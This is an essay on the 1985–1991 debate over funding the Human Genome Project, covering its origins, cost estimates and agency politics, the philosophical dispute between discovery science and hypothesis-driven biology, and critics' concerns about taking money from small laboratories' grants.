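# Discovery science and hypothesis-driven biology in the Human Genome Project debate

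## The proposal to sequence the human genome

The Human Genome Project (HGP) was the publicly funded international effort of 1990 to 2003 to map and sequence human DNA. For five years before it began, biologists argued over whether to pay for sequencing the whole genome or only the parts needed to answer particular questions. Supporters wanted one organized effort to produce a complete sequence that any laboratory could use. Many opponents wanted the money to stay with small laboratories working on their own problems. Biologists had the same argument again in 2010, over cancer genomics, and researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks have since compared their own field with the genome case.

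### Letters, genes and maps

DNA is a long chain molecule made of four kinds of units called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Most human cells hold 46 of these molecules, called chromosomes, in pairs, with one of each pair from the mother and one from the father. The two chromosomes in a pair are almost identical, so one copy of each kind can represent the whole set. This single set, about 3 billion letters long, is the human genome. The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a plan for the project (the NRC report), estimated that printing the genome would take nearly a million pages.

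A gene is a stretch of DNA with a function, which for most genes is to specify a protein. Proteins include the enzymes that drive a cell's chemical reactions and much of the material that gives the cell its structure. To make a protein, the cell first copies the gene into RNA, a related molecule. It then cuts certain segments, the introns, out of the copy and joins the rest, the exons. Finally, it reads the edited RNA three letters at a time, with each triplet specifying one building block of the protein. Signals in the DNA near the gene turn this process on or off, and only some genes are active in any one type of cell. Laboratories can also copy the edited RNA back into DNA. The product, cDNA, contains the expressed gene without its introns.

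Introns can be very long. In a National Research Council table of gene sizes, the insulin gene is 1,700 letters long and its edited message is 400. The gene that is defective in Duchenne muscular dystrophy is more than 2 million letters long, and its message is about 17,000. There are also long stretches of DNA between genes. The committee estimated that about 3 percent of the genome codes for protein, because an average protein needs about 1,000 letters of code and people were thought to have about 100,000 genes, which makes 100 million letters in total. The rest is non-coding DNA. Biologists knew that some of it regulates genes and believed that some helps to organize and copy the chromosomes. They knew of no function for most of it, and a good deal of it may have none, which is why many of them called it "junk".

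A genome map records where genes or other landmarks lie on the chromosomes. Geneticists make one kind, a linkage map, by studying families. When eggs or sperm form, the two chromosomes of a pair exchange segments, and the farther apart two sites lie, the more often an exchange separates them. Two sites with a 1 percent chance of separation are one centimorgan apart, which averages about a million letters in human DNA. The landmarks, called markers, are places where people's DNA differs harmlessly. If a disease and a marker keep appearing together in the same relatives, the disease gene must lie near the marker. This method works even when nobody knows what the gene does.

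A physical map records distances along the DNA itself. In the 1980s, biologists most wanted a physical map made up of an ordered collection of DNA fragments. To make one, researchers would cut up the genome, grow each fragment inside a microbe to keep a renewable supply, and use the overlaps between fragments to work out their order. The full sequence of DNA letters is the physical map at its finest resolution.

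The difference mattered to people hunting for disease genes. In 1983, geneticists used linkage to place the gene for Huntington's disease near the tip of chromosome 4. Seven years of intensive work later, they still had not found it, according to *The Human Genome Project*, a history of the policy decisions by the physician Robert Cook-Deegan. He argued that if researchers had already had ordered fragments of that region, they could have started searching the DNA directly.

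### What sequencing cost

In 1977, Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge, England, and Allan Maxam and Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard each published a practical way to read DNA. Sanger's method became more common. A researcher uses an enzyme to make many copies of a DNA fragment, all starting from the same point, and adds a small amount of a defective version of one letter, such as A. A copy stops growing when the enzyme adds a defective A to it, so the copies have different lengths, each ending at a place where an A belongs. The researcher does the same for C, G and T and sorts the four sets by length in a slab of gel, which can separate copies that differ by a single letter. Reading the copies from shortest to longest gives the order of the letters.

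In the mid-1980s, people usually read the DNA letters by eye from an X-ray film and typed them into a computer. One gel could resolve 250 to 500 letters at a time. At 500 letters per reading, a single pass over the human genome would take 6 million readings, and careful work needed about three passes.

Sequencing had still advanced quickly. Cook-Deegan recounts that Gilbert's first sequence was 24 letters long and took two skilled people two years in the early 1970s. In 1977 Sanger read the first complete genome, the 5,400 letters of a bacterial virus. By 1985, sequencing of the chickenpox virus's 125,000-letter genome was well under way. The human genome is 24,000 times as long. When the National Research Council committee took stock in 1987, GenBank, the public sequence database, held about 15 million letters from all organisms. About 2 million were human, some 0.07 percent of the human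 genome. The longest unbroken human stretch was 150,000 letters around the growth hormone gene.

The committee based its cost figures on a single laboratory worker, who could sequence between 50,000 and 100,000 letters a year for about $100,000 in salary, supplies and overhead, or $1 to $2 a letter. Even at the faster rate, which nobody had yet kept up for long, 3 billion letters would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion. In the Health and Environmental Research Advisory Committee's *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987), scientists advising the US Department of Energy (DOE) estimated $6 billion, because they counted both of DNA's complementary strands, or 6 billion letters. Reading both strands is a check on errors. They also estimated the cost with better machines, which was $1 billion at 17 cents a letter, the price they gave for Japanese machines, and $60 million at the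 one cent they hoped for from automation. None of these figures included isolating the fragments and putting them in order, which they thought might be half of the final cost.

The cost estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, depending on assumptions about equipment that did not yet exist. Anyone who argued in 1986 about whether the sequence was worth its price was also predicting, knowingly or not, how that equipment would develop.

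### Santa Cruz, 1985

The first serious proposal came from Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist and chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz. His laboratory had been the first to purify and map the small virus that Sanger later sequenced. As chancellor, he dealt with astronomers who wanted about $80 million for the world's largest telescope, and he watched California bid for a $6 billion particle accelerator. Biologists never asked for such sums, and Sinsheimer (1989), in *Historical Sketch*, recalled wondering whether they were missing opportunities simply because they did not think on that scale. He also thought that treating inherited disorders rationally would require far more knowledge of the genome than biologists were gathering at their current pace.

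A foundation had given the university $36 million toward the telescope, but the university had to return the gift after a second donor offered to pay for the whole instrument. Sinsheimer hoped to win the money back for biology. According to Cook-Deegan, he looked for a big enough project, rejected several, and settled on sequencing the human genome. Sinsheimer called the possible availability of the money the "immediate impetus" and added that he wanted his young campus to make a name in biology. Two of the colleagues he consulted, Robert Edgar and Harry Noller, wrote a position paper for him in October 1984. They admitted that the project was in some respects a mere "tour de force" and that the sequence might not, at first, yield deep insights, but they counted on its by-products, above all an ordered library of DNA fragments and better techniques.

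Sinsheimer then invited specialists in mapping, sequencing and computing to a workshop at Santa Cruz on May 24 to 26, 1985. Many people thought the idea "crazy or, at best, premature", according to Francis Collins, later head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and his co-authors, quoted in UC Santa Cruz's history of the event. By Sinsheimer's account, the participants came to believe over the weekend that the genome could be sequenced. He was hardly a neutral witness, but he also recorded that several of them still doubted whether it should be. Some disliked bringing "Big Science" into biology, and some saw no reason to sequence noncoding DNA, objections that recurred for years.

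No donor came forward, and the Santa Cruz institute never opened. But Walter Gilbert, a workshop participant who had shared a Nobel Prize for his sequencing method, took the idea to the leading figures of molecular biology.

### Cancer, radiation and the Department of Energy

Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate and president of the Salk Institute in California, came to the same proposal through cancer research. In a March 1986 article in *Science*, he wrote that cancer researchers had first concentrated on causes outside the cell, such as viruses and chemicals, and should now study the cell's own genome. Identifying the DNA changes in tumors requires a standard for comparison. Researchers can breed strains of genetically similar mice, but people differ from one another, so Dulbecco wanted a reference sequence. He also expected the sequence to suggest new hypotheses for biologists to test. Cook-Deegan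 found the link to cancer in particular "imprecise", and a reference sequence would help researchers study any disease that involves changes in DNA. But because Dulbecco had a reputation for caution, the article prompted discussion in laboratories around the world.

By then the Department of Energy was already at work. It had inherited from the atomic weapons program a duty to study radiation's effects on human heredity. In December 1984 it sponsored a meeting on whether the new DNA methods could detect extra mutations in the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The participants concluded that the methods could not do so at any feasible scale of effort. Charles DeLisi, the new head of the department's health and environment office, was reading a draft report on the same subject in late 1985 when he thought of sequencing the whole genome. His colleague David Smith warned him that critics would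 call it drudgery and say that small groups choose their problems better than a directed program can. DeLisi replied that there would be some grind, but that the issue was "whether the grinding should be spread out over 30 years or compressed into 10."

That answer assumes that biologists would eventually get to the whole sequence, which is much of what the two sides disagreed about. DeLisi held a planning workshop in Santa Fe in March 1986, shifted $4.5 million within his 1987 budget to start the work, and agreed on a multiyear plan with the White House budget office by the end of 1986. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico became his patron. Domenici asked a panel on the future of his state's two weapons laboratories, "What happens if peace breaks out?", and wanted other work for them.

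Cook-Deegan (1994) points out in *The Gene Wars* that none of the project's three main instigators, Sinsheimer, DeLisi and Dulbecco, was a human geneticist. In his view, the project began as a technological vision, and geneticists later recaptured parts of it. That fits the record of Sinsheimer and DeLisi well. It fits Dulbecco less neatly because he started from a medical problem, though he asked for a general tool.

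### The Cold Spring Harbor debate and the $3 billion

In June 1986 more than 300 people gathered at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island, for a symposium on human molecular biology. The laboratory's director, James Watson, had worked out the double-helix structure of DNA with Francis Crick in 1953. Watson added an evening session on the genome proposal, chaired by Gilbert and Paul Berg, another Nobel laureate. Berg tried to start with the proposal's scientific merits, but Gilbert began writing numbers.

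Gilbert said that laboratories were adding about 2 million letters a year, and that at that rate a reference sequence would take a thousand years. Ordinary improvement might bring that down to a hundred. A dedicated effort of 30,000 person-years could do it far sooner, and at a dollar a letter it would cost about $3 billion. David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate and at first a skeptic, also estimated a hundred years. *Notes from a Revolution*, a retrospective in Issues in Science and Technology that is favorable to the project, accepts that this estimate would have been about right if the technology of 1985 had not improved.

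The cost stirred up the audience. David Botstein, a geneticist who had helped invent modern linkage mapping, answered that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimeter at a time, they would still be in North Dakota. He warned his colleagues against becoming "indentured" to a mindless sequencing project, and the audience applauded. Most of the molecular biologists there saw the DOE plan as a bureaucratic scheme that threatened their own grants.

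The $3 billion figure stayed with the project from then on, although Cook-Deegan notes that nobody had yet made reliable projections for its parts. He also compares it with spending by the NIH, which pays for most American biomedical research, a comparison mostly missing from the debate. At its rate of spending at the time, the NIH would spend $150 billion to $200 billion over the project's ten or twenty years, so the genome might take 1 to 2 percent of that. This share was small, but it may not have seemed so to researchers who were unsure their grants would be renewed.

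### Two agencies and a start

Over the following months the dispute shifted from whether to have a project to what it should contain and who should run it. A National Research Council committee that included Botstein and other skeptics worked out a version most of them could accept, and in February 1988 it recommended $200 million a year in new funding.

The choice of agency was harder to settle. James Wyngaarden, the director of the NIH, first heard of the DOE plan at a meeting in London in June 1986. Cook-Deegan reports that the idea shocked him, and that he compared it to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, offering to build a stealth bomber. The DOE's advisers disagreed. In April 1987 the Health and Environmental Research Advisory Committee told the department that it alone had the background and structure for the task. Biologists had characterized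 only about 500 human genes, and the committee's chairman, Mortimer Mendelsohn, contrasted the "inefficient one-gene-at-a-time" work of single laboratories with a coordinated reading of the whole genome. The recommendation is weak evidence that the DOE was the right agency. Cook-Deegan interviewed the members of the subcommittee that drafted it and found that at least 7 of the 14 had reservations about giving the department a blank check. They went along because the NIH seemed to be doing nothing and they wanted somebody to do the work.

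Congress never chose between the NIH and the DOE. It gave the NIH $17.2 million for genome research in fiscal year 1988, and the DOE had asked for $12 million. After the Senate voted 88 to 1 for a bill that would have imposed a joint structure, the agencies signed a cooperation agreement in the fall of 1988 to keep the House from passing it too. Wyngaarden put Watson in charge of the NIH effort around the same time. By 1990 the agencies' combined genome budget was $87 million.

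Opposition to the project intensified again in 1990. Cook-Deegan's *Chronology* (1994) lists two letter-writing campaigns against it and a published protest from microbiologists at Harvard Medical School, all between February and August. These efforts came too late to stop the project. Watson had declared that its first years had been spent getting organized and that the HGP would officially begin with fiscal year 1991, which opened in October 1990.

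In June 2000 Jim Kent, a graduate student at UC Santa Cruz, finished assembling the first working draft of the sequence, days before it was announced at a White House press conference. The public consortium published its draft in February 2001 and declared the sequence complete in April 2003. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the first gap-free sequence of a human genome in 2022.

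## What "hypothesis-driven" and "hypothesis-free" mean

In hypothesis-driven research, scientists choose which observations to make based on a stated conjecture. For example, a biologist who suspects that a gene causes a disease might sequence only that gene in patients and healthy people. In discovery science, researchers list all the elements of a system, such as every letter of a genome, without first conjecturing how the system works. Thomas, in *Beyond Serendipity*, attributes the term "discovery science" to Leroy Hood, whose laboratory developed the automated DNA sequencer. Hood, in *A Personal View of Molecular Technology and How It Has Changed Biology* (2002), credits the Human Genome Project with introducing discovery science.

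Biologists did hypothesis-free research before it had that name. Before he became a leader of the British part of the HGP, John Sulston followed the cell divisions of a developing worm. *Here is the evidence, now what is the hypothesis?* (Kell and Oliver, 2004) opens with his recollection that this work required no question except "What happens next?"

Philosophers of science have their own term, exploratory experimentation. Beauchemin and Staley (2024), in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, argue that an experiment's context and aims make it exploratory, not anything intrinsic to it. By that standard, reading a stretch of DNA can be exploratory when a laboratory does it to fill a gap in a map, but not when it does it to check a suspicion about one gene. Beauchemin and Staley also report that Friedrich Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent introduced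 the term independently in the 1990s. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, had in mind periods when scientists have no theory of a subject and perhaps not even the concepts to describe it. Biologists in 1985 already knew how genes specify proteins, so the idea needed some adjustment to cover genome projects.

### One question about yeast, two experiments

Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, made the adjustment by comparing two studies of yeast. Before a yeast cell divides, it copies its DNA and makes more histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford's group wanted to know how the cell controls the histone supply. It might make more RNA from the histone genes at the right moment, or keep the RNA steady and turn it into protein faster. The group grew yeast cells that were all at the same stage, took samples every few minutes, and measured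 the histone RNA with a Northern blot, which handles one kind of RNA at a time and can take more than a day. The RNA rose and fell over the cycle, so the cell was controlling histones at least partly through their RNA. Over about two decades, experiments like this one found roughly 100 genes whose activity follows the cell cycle.

In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues sampled yeast in much the same way but measured virtually all of its RNA at once. They used a microarray, a glass slide with a grid of tiny spots, each holding DNA from a different gene. They made about 400,000 measurements and identified some 800 genes whose RNA levels vary with the cell cycle. David Botstein, a co-author, had spoken at Cold Spring Harbor against the sequencing project.

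The two totals measure different achievements. Biologists had also worked out how the cell regulates the 100 genes, while the 800 were a catalogue of statistical patterns. But Spellman's group then looked at the DNA that switches these genes on, found similarities, and proposed that these explained why the genes behave alike. The group also put the data on a website, and other laboratories used them to study their own questions.

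Franklin's explanation distinguishes between local theory and theoretical background. Hereford's group had a local theory, meaning specific ideas about histones and what might control them. Spellman's group had none and no reason to prefer one gene over another. Both groups had the same background knowledge of the stages of the cell cycle, and both knew that cells change what they do by changing which genes are active. Franklin suggests that biologists who call their work exploratory mean that it lacks a local theory. An experimenter without the theoretical background would be doing the kind of crazy experiment that the physicist George Darwin reportedly recommended trying occasionally, like blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning.

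Other philosophers reached similar conclusions from other cases. *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation* (Waters 2007) describes exploratory experiments as typically informed by theory but not driven by it, and treats parts of the difference between exploratory and theory-driven experiments as matters of degree. In *On microRNA and the Need for Exploratory Experimentation in Post-Genomic Molecular Biology*, Burian (2008) examines the discovery of microRNAs, small RNA molecules that regulate genes, and concludes that molecular biology needs exploratory work and that grant reviewers should take this into account. In *Exploratory experimentation and scientific practice*, O'Malley (2008) examines the discovery of a gene for a light-sensitive protein in DNA from marine bacteria that nobody had suspected of using light. She finds that simply dividing experiments into theory-driven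 and exploratory is too coarse for this history, and adds a category, "natural history experimentation".

### Hypothesis, theory and purpose

People who call a project hypothesis-free may mean any of three things. They may mean that nobody has predicted what the measurements will show, that no theory justifies measuring one thing rather than another, or that the project has no purpose because nobody can say what the data would be for.

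A study can easily have a theory and a purpose without a hypothesis about its result. Spellman's experiment did, and so does a plan that Hood put forward in 2026, which FAS's *A conversation with Lee Hood on The Human Phenome Initiative* describes. He wants to measure proteins, other molecules and gut microbes in a large population to detect disease early and help people avoid it, but he does not say in advance which molecules will matter.

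A dispute in the journal *Genome Research* shows what happens when the three meanings are confused. In the editorial *Hypothesis-Limited Research*, Goodman (1999) granted that collecting data without a hypothesis had once been wasteful because each measurement cost so much. She argued that, with automation, data nobody ever used might add little expense, and a shared pool would save laboratories from repeating one another's experiments. She also argued that a hypothesis can keep a researcher so focused on one goal that they miss an unexpected pattern. Her examples of discoveries that "the data alone revealed" included Copernicus's astronomy, Darwin's theory of evolution and Barbara McClintock's discovery of DNA segments that move around the genome. These are weak evidence for a funding policy because she chose them knowing that they had succeeded and did not count the data collections that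 produced no discoveries.

Goodman called genome sequencing one of the largest hypothesis-free collections in biology. She also wrote about storing data without thought for their use, exploring with no preconceived notion of what one might find, and "mindless gathering". In two pages she claimed all three kinds of freedom for the same activity, and her critics criticized the two she did not need to claim.

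*Unlimited Hypothesis Research* (2000), a reply from the Montreal Genome Centre, disputed the claim about purpose. The HGP's founders had known some uses for the sequence from the start, even if they could not foresee all of them. The reply accepted that the sequence was invaluable but denied that this made it worth any price, and noted that measurements would always cost something. In later discussion with Goodman, its author added that researchers who use up biopsies and other scarce samples without planning the right controls may find that none of the data are usable. Goodman agreed that some forethought was necessary. She had meant only that scientists should not limit data collection to what a particular hypothesis requires.

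Łastowski and Makałowski discussed the role of theory in *Methodological Function of Hypotheses in Science* (2000). They argued that facts alone do not show what they explain. Researchers simplify a problem by assuming that some features are inessential, and they select data based on these assumptions. They then keep or reject hypotheses according to the data, so facts limit hypotheses, not the reverse. In her response, Goodman restated the order of work she had in mind: collect data, look for patterns, form hypotheses, and test them. She explained that she was really objecting to the way laboratories, and especially funding agencies, habitually demand the hypothesis first.

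After these concessions, little of the original quarrel was left. Both sides accepted planning and testing, but the Montreal reply and Goodman still disagreed about whether measurements had become cheap enough to make without a specific question. Neither gave any figures.

### Can anyone observe without a hypothesis?

Kell and Oliver noted that one can always invent a hypothesis for a survey, such as that the data will be useful. They therefore reserved the word for a specific proposition about how a system behaves, which leads to a prediction that an experiment can check. By this definition, much biological research has started without a hypothesis. Erwin Chargaff, for example, measured the proportions of the four DNA letters in different species to see how the species differed. He found that the amounts of A and T matched in all of them, as did those of G and C. He called this regularity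 "perhaps meaningless", but it became an important clue to the double helix.

Kell and Oliver describe science as a cycle in which data lead to ideas and ideas lead to new data. They criticize research that always starts from ideas. When biologists sequenced whole genomes, they found that they had missed about 40 percent of the genes, even in well-studied organisms. Kell and Oliver suggest that this happened because geneticists had designed experiments with yes-or-no results, such as whether a colony grows, which would not detect a mutation that only slows growth slightly. They offer this explanation as plausible and do not test it, but Oliver had led the sequencing of the first yeast chromosome and had seen the problem first-hand.

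Ratti (2015), in *Big Data Biology*, argued that data-driven studies are part of the ordinary search for biological mechanisms. Some work by elimination. For example, a scan of the whole genome for DNA variants that are more common in patients lets researchers set aside most of the genome and study the few remaining candidates in the laboratory. Other studies supply generalizations that help researchers decide which candidates to pursue first. If Ratti is right, large surveys are an early step in hypothesis-driven research rather than an alternative to it.

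The argument resumed in 2020, when the biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher published an editorial called "A hypothesis is a liability". They separated "day science", which tests ideas, from "night science", which generates them, and argued that having a hypothesis hinders night science. Their evidence was an experiment in which students analyzed made-up data on people's body mass index, sex and daily steps. Some students received three hypotheses to consider, and the others only had to say what they concluded. A plot of the data showed a waving gorilla, which students without a hypothesis were almost five times as likely to find. But the result is fragile. According to a reader's comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, nine students without a hypothesis found the gorilla, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if only eight had.

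In *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues also objected that everyone recognizes a gorilla, whereas a scientific discovery is by definition something nobody has seen before and does not simply stand out in a plot. They cited a study in which 83 percent of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They concluded that what people see depends on the question they are asking, since the radiologists would presumably have found the gorilla if someone had asked them to look for anything unusual. Yanai and Lercher could have cited the same study for their own side. Felin and colleagues extended their argument to instruments and statistical methods, because even in a search without a stated hypothesis, the choice of tools reflects a guess about what there is to find.

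They admitted that this might seem to stretch the meaning of "hypothesis", and it does. If choosing an instrument counts as a hypothesis, then no research is hypothesis-free, and anyone who objected to the HGP for lacking a hypothesis was mistaken. But biologists would still have had to decide whether to sequence one gene or all of them. Franklin's terms describe the situation better. Felin and colleagues make a good case that observation always needs some theoretical background, but this doesn't settle whether it needs a local theory. Yanai and Lercher accepted the need for background. In a passage that Gelman quotes in *“Day science” and “Night science” are the same thing—if done right!*, they wrote that an explorer must compare each pattern with "an elaborate mental background that represents the expected". Gelman advised making that background explicit, because a pattern is unexpected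 only relative to some expectation, and a more detailed model of the expected makes surprises easier to spot.

Background assumptions can also lead researchers to overlook things. Plutynski describes a case in *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*, a study of the American program that sequenced 33 types of cancer. Researchers in the program assumed that mutations are the main causes of cancer and that they could separate the mutations that drive a tumor from those that merely accompany it. Their analyses left out the structure of the tissue around the tumor, which affects how the disease progresses. They left it out because they had chosen their measurements using a theory that gave it no role, not because they had tested it and ruled it out.

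### A star catalogue, a drug screen and silenced genes

An astronomer who compiles a star catalogue records the position and brightness of every star above some limit, with no hypothesis about where the next star will be. But correcting the positions for the bending of light in the atmosphere takes a good deal of theory, and navigators have used such catalogues for centuries. Kell and Oliver's classic example of hypothesis-free discovery also comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler compared the planets' distances from the sun with the times they take to go around it, and found that the square of the time is proportional to the cube of the distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to go around, and 5.2 cubed and 11.86 squared both come to about 141. Newton later explained why the relationship holds. Kepler had no hypothesis about this formula, but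 the example is not entirely pure, because he had been looking for a hidden harmony in the planets' orbits for years and was convinced there was something to find.

A drug screen can be hypothesis-free about the compounds and hypothesis-driven about the disease. Chemists test thousands of compounds for an effect, often on a single protein, without predicting which will work. A speaker in the National Academies' *The New Biology* described large screens as a way to "toss the dice in a very systematic and controlled way". But a company usually picks the protein because it believes that blocking that protein will help patients, which is a hypothesis in Kell and Oliver's strict sense.

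Genome-wide gene silencing is harder to classify. Short RNA molecules that match a gene's message can make a cell destroy that message, which largely shuts the gene down. Researchers do this for every known gene in turn and look for a chosen effect, such as the death of cancer cells. Like a sequencing project, this covers the whole genome, and the researchers don't guess in advance which genes will matter. But they also intervene, as in a classical experiment, to answer a definite question, such as which genes cancer cells need to survive. The cancer biologist Robert Weinberg, who argued in 2010 for putting hypotheses first, called the method a blend of old and new. His description suggests that he could accept a survey of all genes when it served a question about what they do.

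### In what sense the HGP was hypothesis-free

The Human Genome Project had no hypothesis about its result. Biologists did have expectations, such as the National Research Council committee's figure of 100,000 genes, but nobody designed the sequencing to test them, and the project made no prediction that a sequence could have contradicted.

The planners of the Human Genome Project did rely on a theory. They chose to record the order of DNA's letters because that order specifies proteins, and they used one reference sequence to represent everyone because human genomes are so similar. They did not plan to record how chromosomes fold or which proteins sit on them, which a full description of a chromosome would include. The project's opponents relied on the same theory. Those who saw no reason to sequence noncoding DNA based that judgment on what biologists already knew about genes.

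The project also had a purpose. Its supporters wanted to detect mutations, study tumors and find disease genes faster. Elke Jordan, who helped to set up the genome office at the NIH, recalls in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project* that the project was "plan-driven research with quantitative goals", unlike the investigator-led work the agency normally funded. These purposes justified sequencing some parts of the genome more than others. Researchers looking for disease genes needed the genes and a map to reach them, and had much less use for the long stretches of DNA between genes.

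The lack of a hypothesis is a reason to refuse money only if undirected measurements also yield less for the price than directed ones. The critics therefore had to argue about purpose and cost, and their best argument was that for most of the genome's 3 billion letters, nobody could name a use worth the dollar or two it would cost to sequence each one.

Franklin's account helps show when such a claim holds. A narrow instrument takes one or a few measurements at a time, so a scientist who measures at random will mostly find nothing, and a hypothesis saves time and money. A wide instrument takes thousands at a time, so the scientist depends much less on guessing well. Franklin argues this informally, and she judges efficiency by how many causal relationships an experiment finds. That measure fits sequencing only loosely and ignores how important each relationship is, but her main point still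 applies. The sequencing gels of 1986 were narrow instruments, so the critics were probably right then to prefer chosen targets. By 1999, when Goodman wrote, machines had made sequencing far wider and cheaper.

The usual grant system had done little to produce those machines. Hood recalled that the NIH turned down two requests in the early 1980s to fund work on automated sequencing. Reviewers objected that it was impossible, or that graduate students could do the work for less. He was complaining about his own rejected proposals, but his group went on to build the prototype with Applied Biosystems, and automated fluorescent sequencers became the key technology for sequencing the human genome.

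## The critics' case against the project

Besides objecting that the project lacked a hypothesis, critics argued between 1986 and 1991 that it would take money from small laboratories, teach young scientists nothing, cure nobody and make biology more political. A biologist could accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Some critics also feared social harm, which *Who's Afraid of the Human Genome Project?* (1995) treats separately from the project's scientific merit.

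Many of the objections survive in letters from 1990. In February, Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to William Raub, the acting director of the NIH, that the project was "mediocre science and terrible science policy". According to press reports noted by Cook-Deegan (1994) in *Early Skirmishes*, he sent copies to 500 scientists. Altmann (1990), a graduate student at Berkeley, responded to Rechsteiner's letter in March by writing to Raub that the project was a "dangerous waste of national resources". In *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, an exhibit by the NIH's genome institute, Utz counts 55 people from 33 academic institutions who wrote to Raub.

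It is hard to tell how many biologists agreed with the critics. Many of the writers enclosed Rechsteiner's letter or borrowed his sentences, and two professors at the University of Minnesota sent nearly identical texts. John Hildebrand, a neurobiologist at the University of Arizona, sensed that "a very large majority" of his colleagues thought the project a bad idea. But Cook-Deegan cites a survey by the University of California at Los Angeles in which academic researchers judged it worthwhile by 35 to 31. That survey went mainly to industrial groups with an interest in the project, so it is no better a guide to what biologists in general thought.

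### Data without a question

*The Case Against Gene Sequencing* (1987), by Robert Weinberg of the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, was one of the sharpest arguments against sequencing. Weinberg observed that opponents had kept fairly quiet in public because it seemed foolhardy to argue against a mountain of new data. Unlike many critics, he expected biologists to overcome the project's technical problems "in short order", but he doubted the value of the sequence data. Cook-Deegan quotes his worry that geneticists would be "wading through a sea of drivel" to reach "a few tiny islands of information".

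This argument holds only if most of the genome is uninformative and researchers can find the informative parts more cheaply another way. Many biologists believed the first premise because most of the genome does not code for protein. In *There are two large questions*, Weinberg proposed sequencing cDNA instead, the DNA copies of expressed genes. He admitted that this had technical problems too, but expected the results to be far more useful and to apply at once to many problems. Cataloguing cDNA does not test a hypothesis either, so at this stage Weinberg objected more to what the catalogue would contain than to making one.

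Other critics doubted that anyone could understand a sequence by reading it. In *Gene Sequencing*, a letter to The Scientist, Kushner granted that computers could already scan DNA for likely genes and control signals, but said that without supporting data the results were "purely hypothetical". Sallie Boggs of the University of Pittsburgh pointed out to Raub that many ordinary grants also included plans to isolate a gene, but wrote that those researchers "know why, and what use the information will be put to". Andras Lacko, a scientist in Texas, complained of a double standard, since NIH reviewers routinely rejected proposals for lacking specific goals.

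Walter Gilbert, the project's most prominent advocate at Cold Spring Harbor in 1986, conceded part of the critics' case. Cook-Deegan quotes him warning against confusing the sequence with "a total knowledge of all science". The purpose, Gilbert said, was to speed up what laboratories were already doing one gene at a time. He also thought deciding in advance which parts to read would take more work than reading everything and then choosing. James Watson, who headed the NIH effort, told a meeting of sequencing enthusiasts in October 1990 that it was time to produce data in bulk and let their usefulness convince the skeptics.

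In *Lessons Learned, Promises Kept*, the keynote speech at a 1996 genome meeting, the mouse geneticist Shirley Tilghman recalled the fear that the sequence would sit unread in a "huge white elephant of a data base" (Tilghman 1996). She answered with cases in which one scientist's survey had solved another's problem. In one case, the survey was of fruit fly embryos, whose nuclei divide in unison 13 times and then begin to divide in separate patches. Victoria Foe published a detailed map of the patches in 1989. That same year, Bruce Edgar and Patrick O'Farrell were studying *string*, a gene without which division stops after the 13th round. They saw that *string* was active in exactly the pattern Foe had mapped, and so discovered what controls the patches.

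Tilghman's own laboratory had a similar experience with *Fused*, a mutation that kinks a mouse's tail and, in its most severe form, causes an embryo to start growing more than one body axis. Geneticists had known about the mutation since 1937 but had no way to find the gene. Tilghman's group found it using better maps and a new library of mouse DNA. They compared its sequence with those in the public database and saw that it resembled genes that suppress certain signals in cells, which suggested that the gene normally prevents extra axes from forming. This was only a hypothesis, as Kushner had warned such interpretations would be, but the laboratory had not had one to test before.

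Tilghman chose successes for a friendly audience, and her examples do not show how much of a whole genome would prove useful. But they expose a flaw in Boggs's argument, because in both cases somebody looked at the data with a question in mind, and that person did not have to be the one who collected them.

### Whether small grants would pay for it

Nearly every letter writer brought up the project's cost. Most NIH money went to investigator-initiated grants, known as R01s, which scientists won by proposing their own projects to a panel of peers. Rechsteiner calculated that the project's $200 million a year could pay for 1,000 of them. Watson had called the sum "not all that much money". Rechsteiner replied that to a struggling assistant professor facing a tenure decision, it might look like all the money in the world.

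Grant money was in fact scarce. An assistant professor at Michigan State University reported that the panel considering his application would fund only 13 or 14 percent of the applications before it. Samuel Cukierman, at the University of California at Riverside, had just received a score that the NIH gives to outstanding or excellent proposals, but he got no funding. He had asked for less than $100,000 a year, which would have helped him train two graduate students and two postdoctoral fellows.

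But the genome project had done little to cause the shortage. Cook-Deegan traces it mainly to a reform that scientists had requested. In 1986 the NIH began to make grants longer so that researchers would spend less time applying for them. The average grant grew from 3.3 years in 1982 to 4.3 years in 1990, and its annual cost rose from $107,000 to $208,000, mostly because of personnel. Commitments to existing grants rose from 67 percent of the NIH budget in 1985 to 76 percent in 1990. NIH officials had expected fewer applications once grants lasted longer, but the number stayed the same. The share of applications that won new grants fell from a third to a quarter.

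The critics also overestimated the project's size. The $200 million was a target for the NIH and the Department of Energy together, and the energy department's part would not have gone to R01s. In 1990 the NIH spent $59.5 million on genome research, enough for fewer than 300 average grants. That July, Bernard Davis, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues wrote in *Science* that the project's funding would equal more than 20 percent of the funding for all other biomedical research. They did not explain the figure. Cook-Deegan calculated that the uncommitted part of the NIH's genome request for 1991 equaled 4 or 5 percent of the money for new and competing grants, and Davis himself used 5 percent in his Senate testimony.

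Supporters answered that the project would use only new money. Elke Jordan, deputy director of the NIH genome center, who replied to each of the letters sent to Raub, argued that a fresh objective would persuade Congress to enlarge the whole research budget. Christopher Mathews, a biochemist at Oregon State University, told Raub that "virtually no one in the research community believes that". Cook-Deegan thought the argument was mostly true but a mistake, because critics could ask why, if the project was so important, it should not compete with other research for existing funds.

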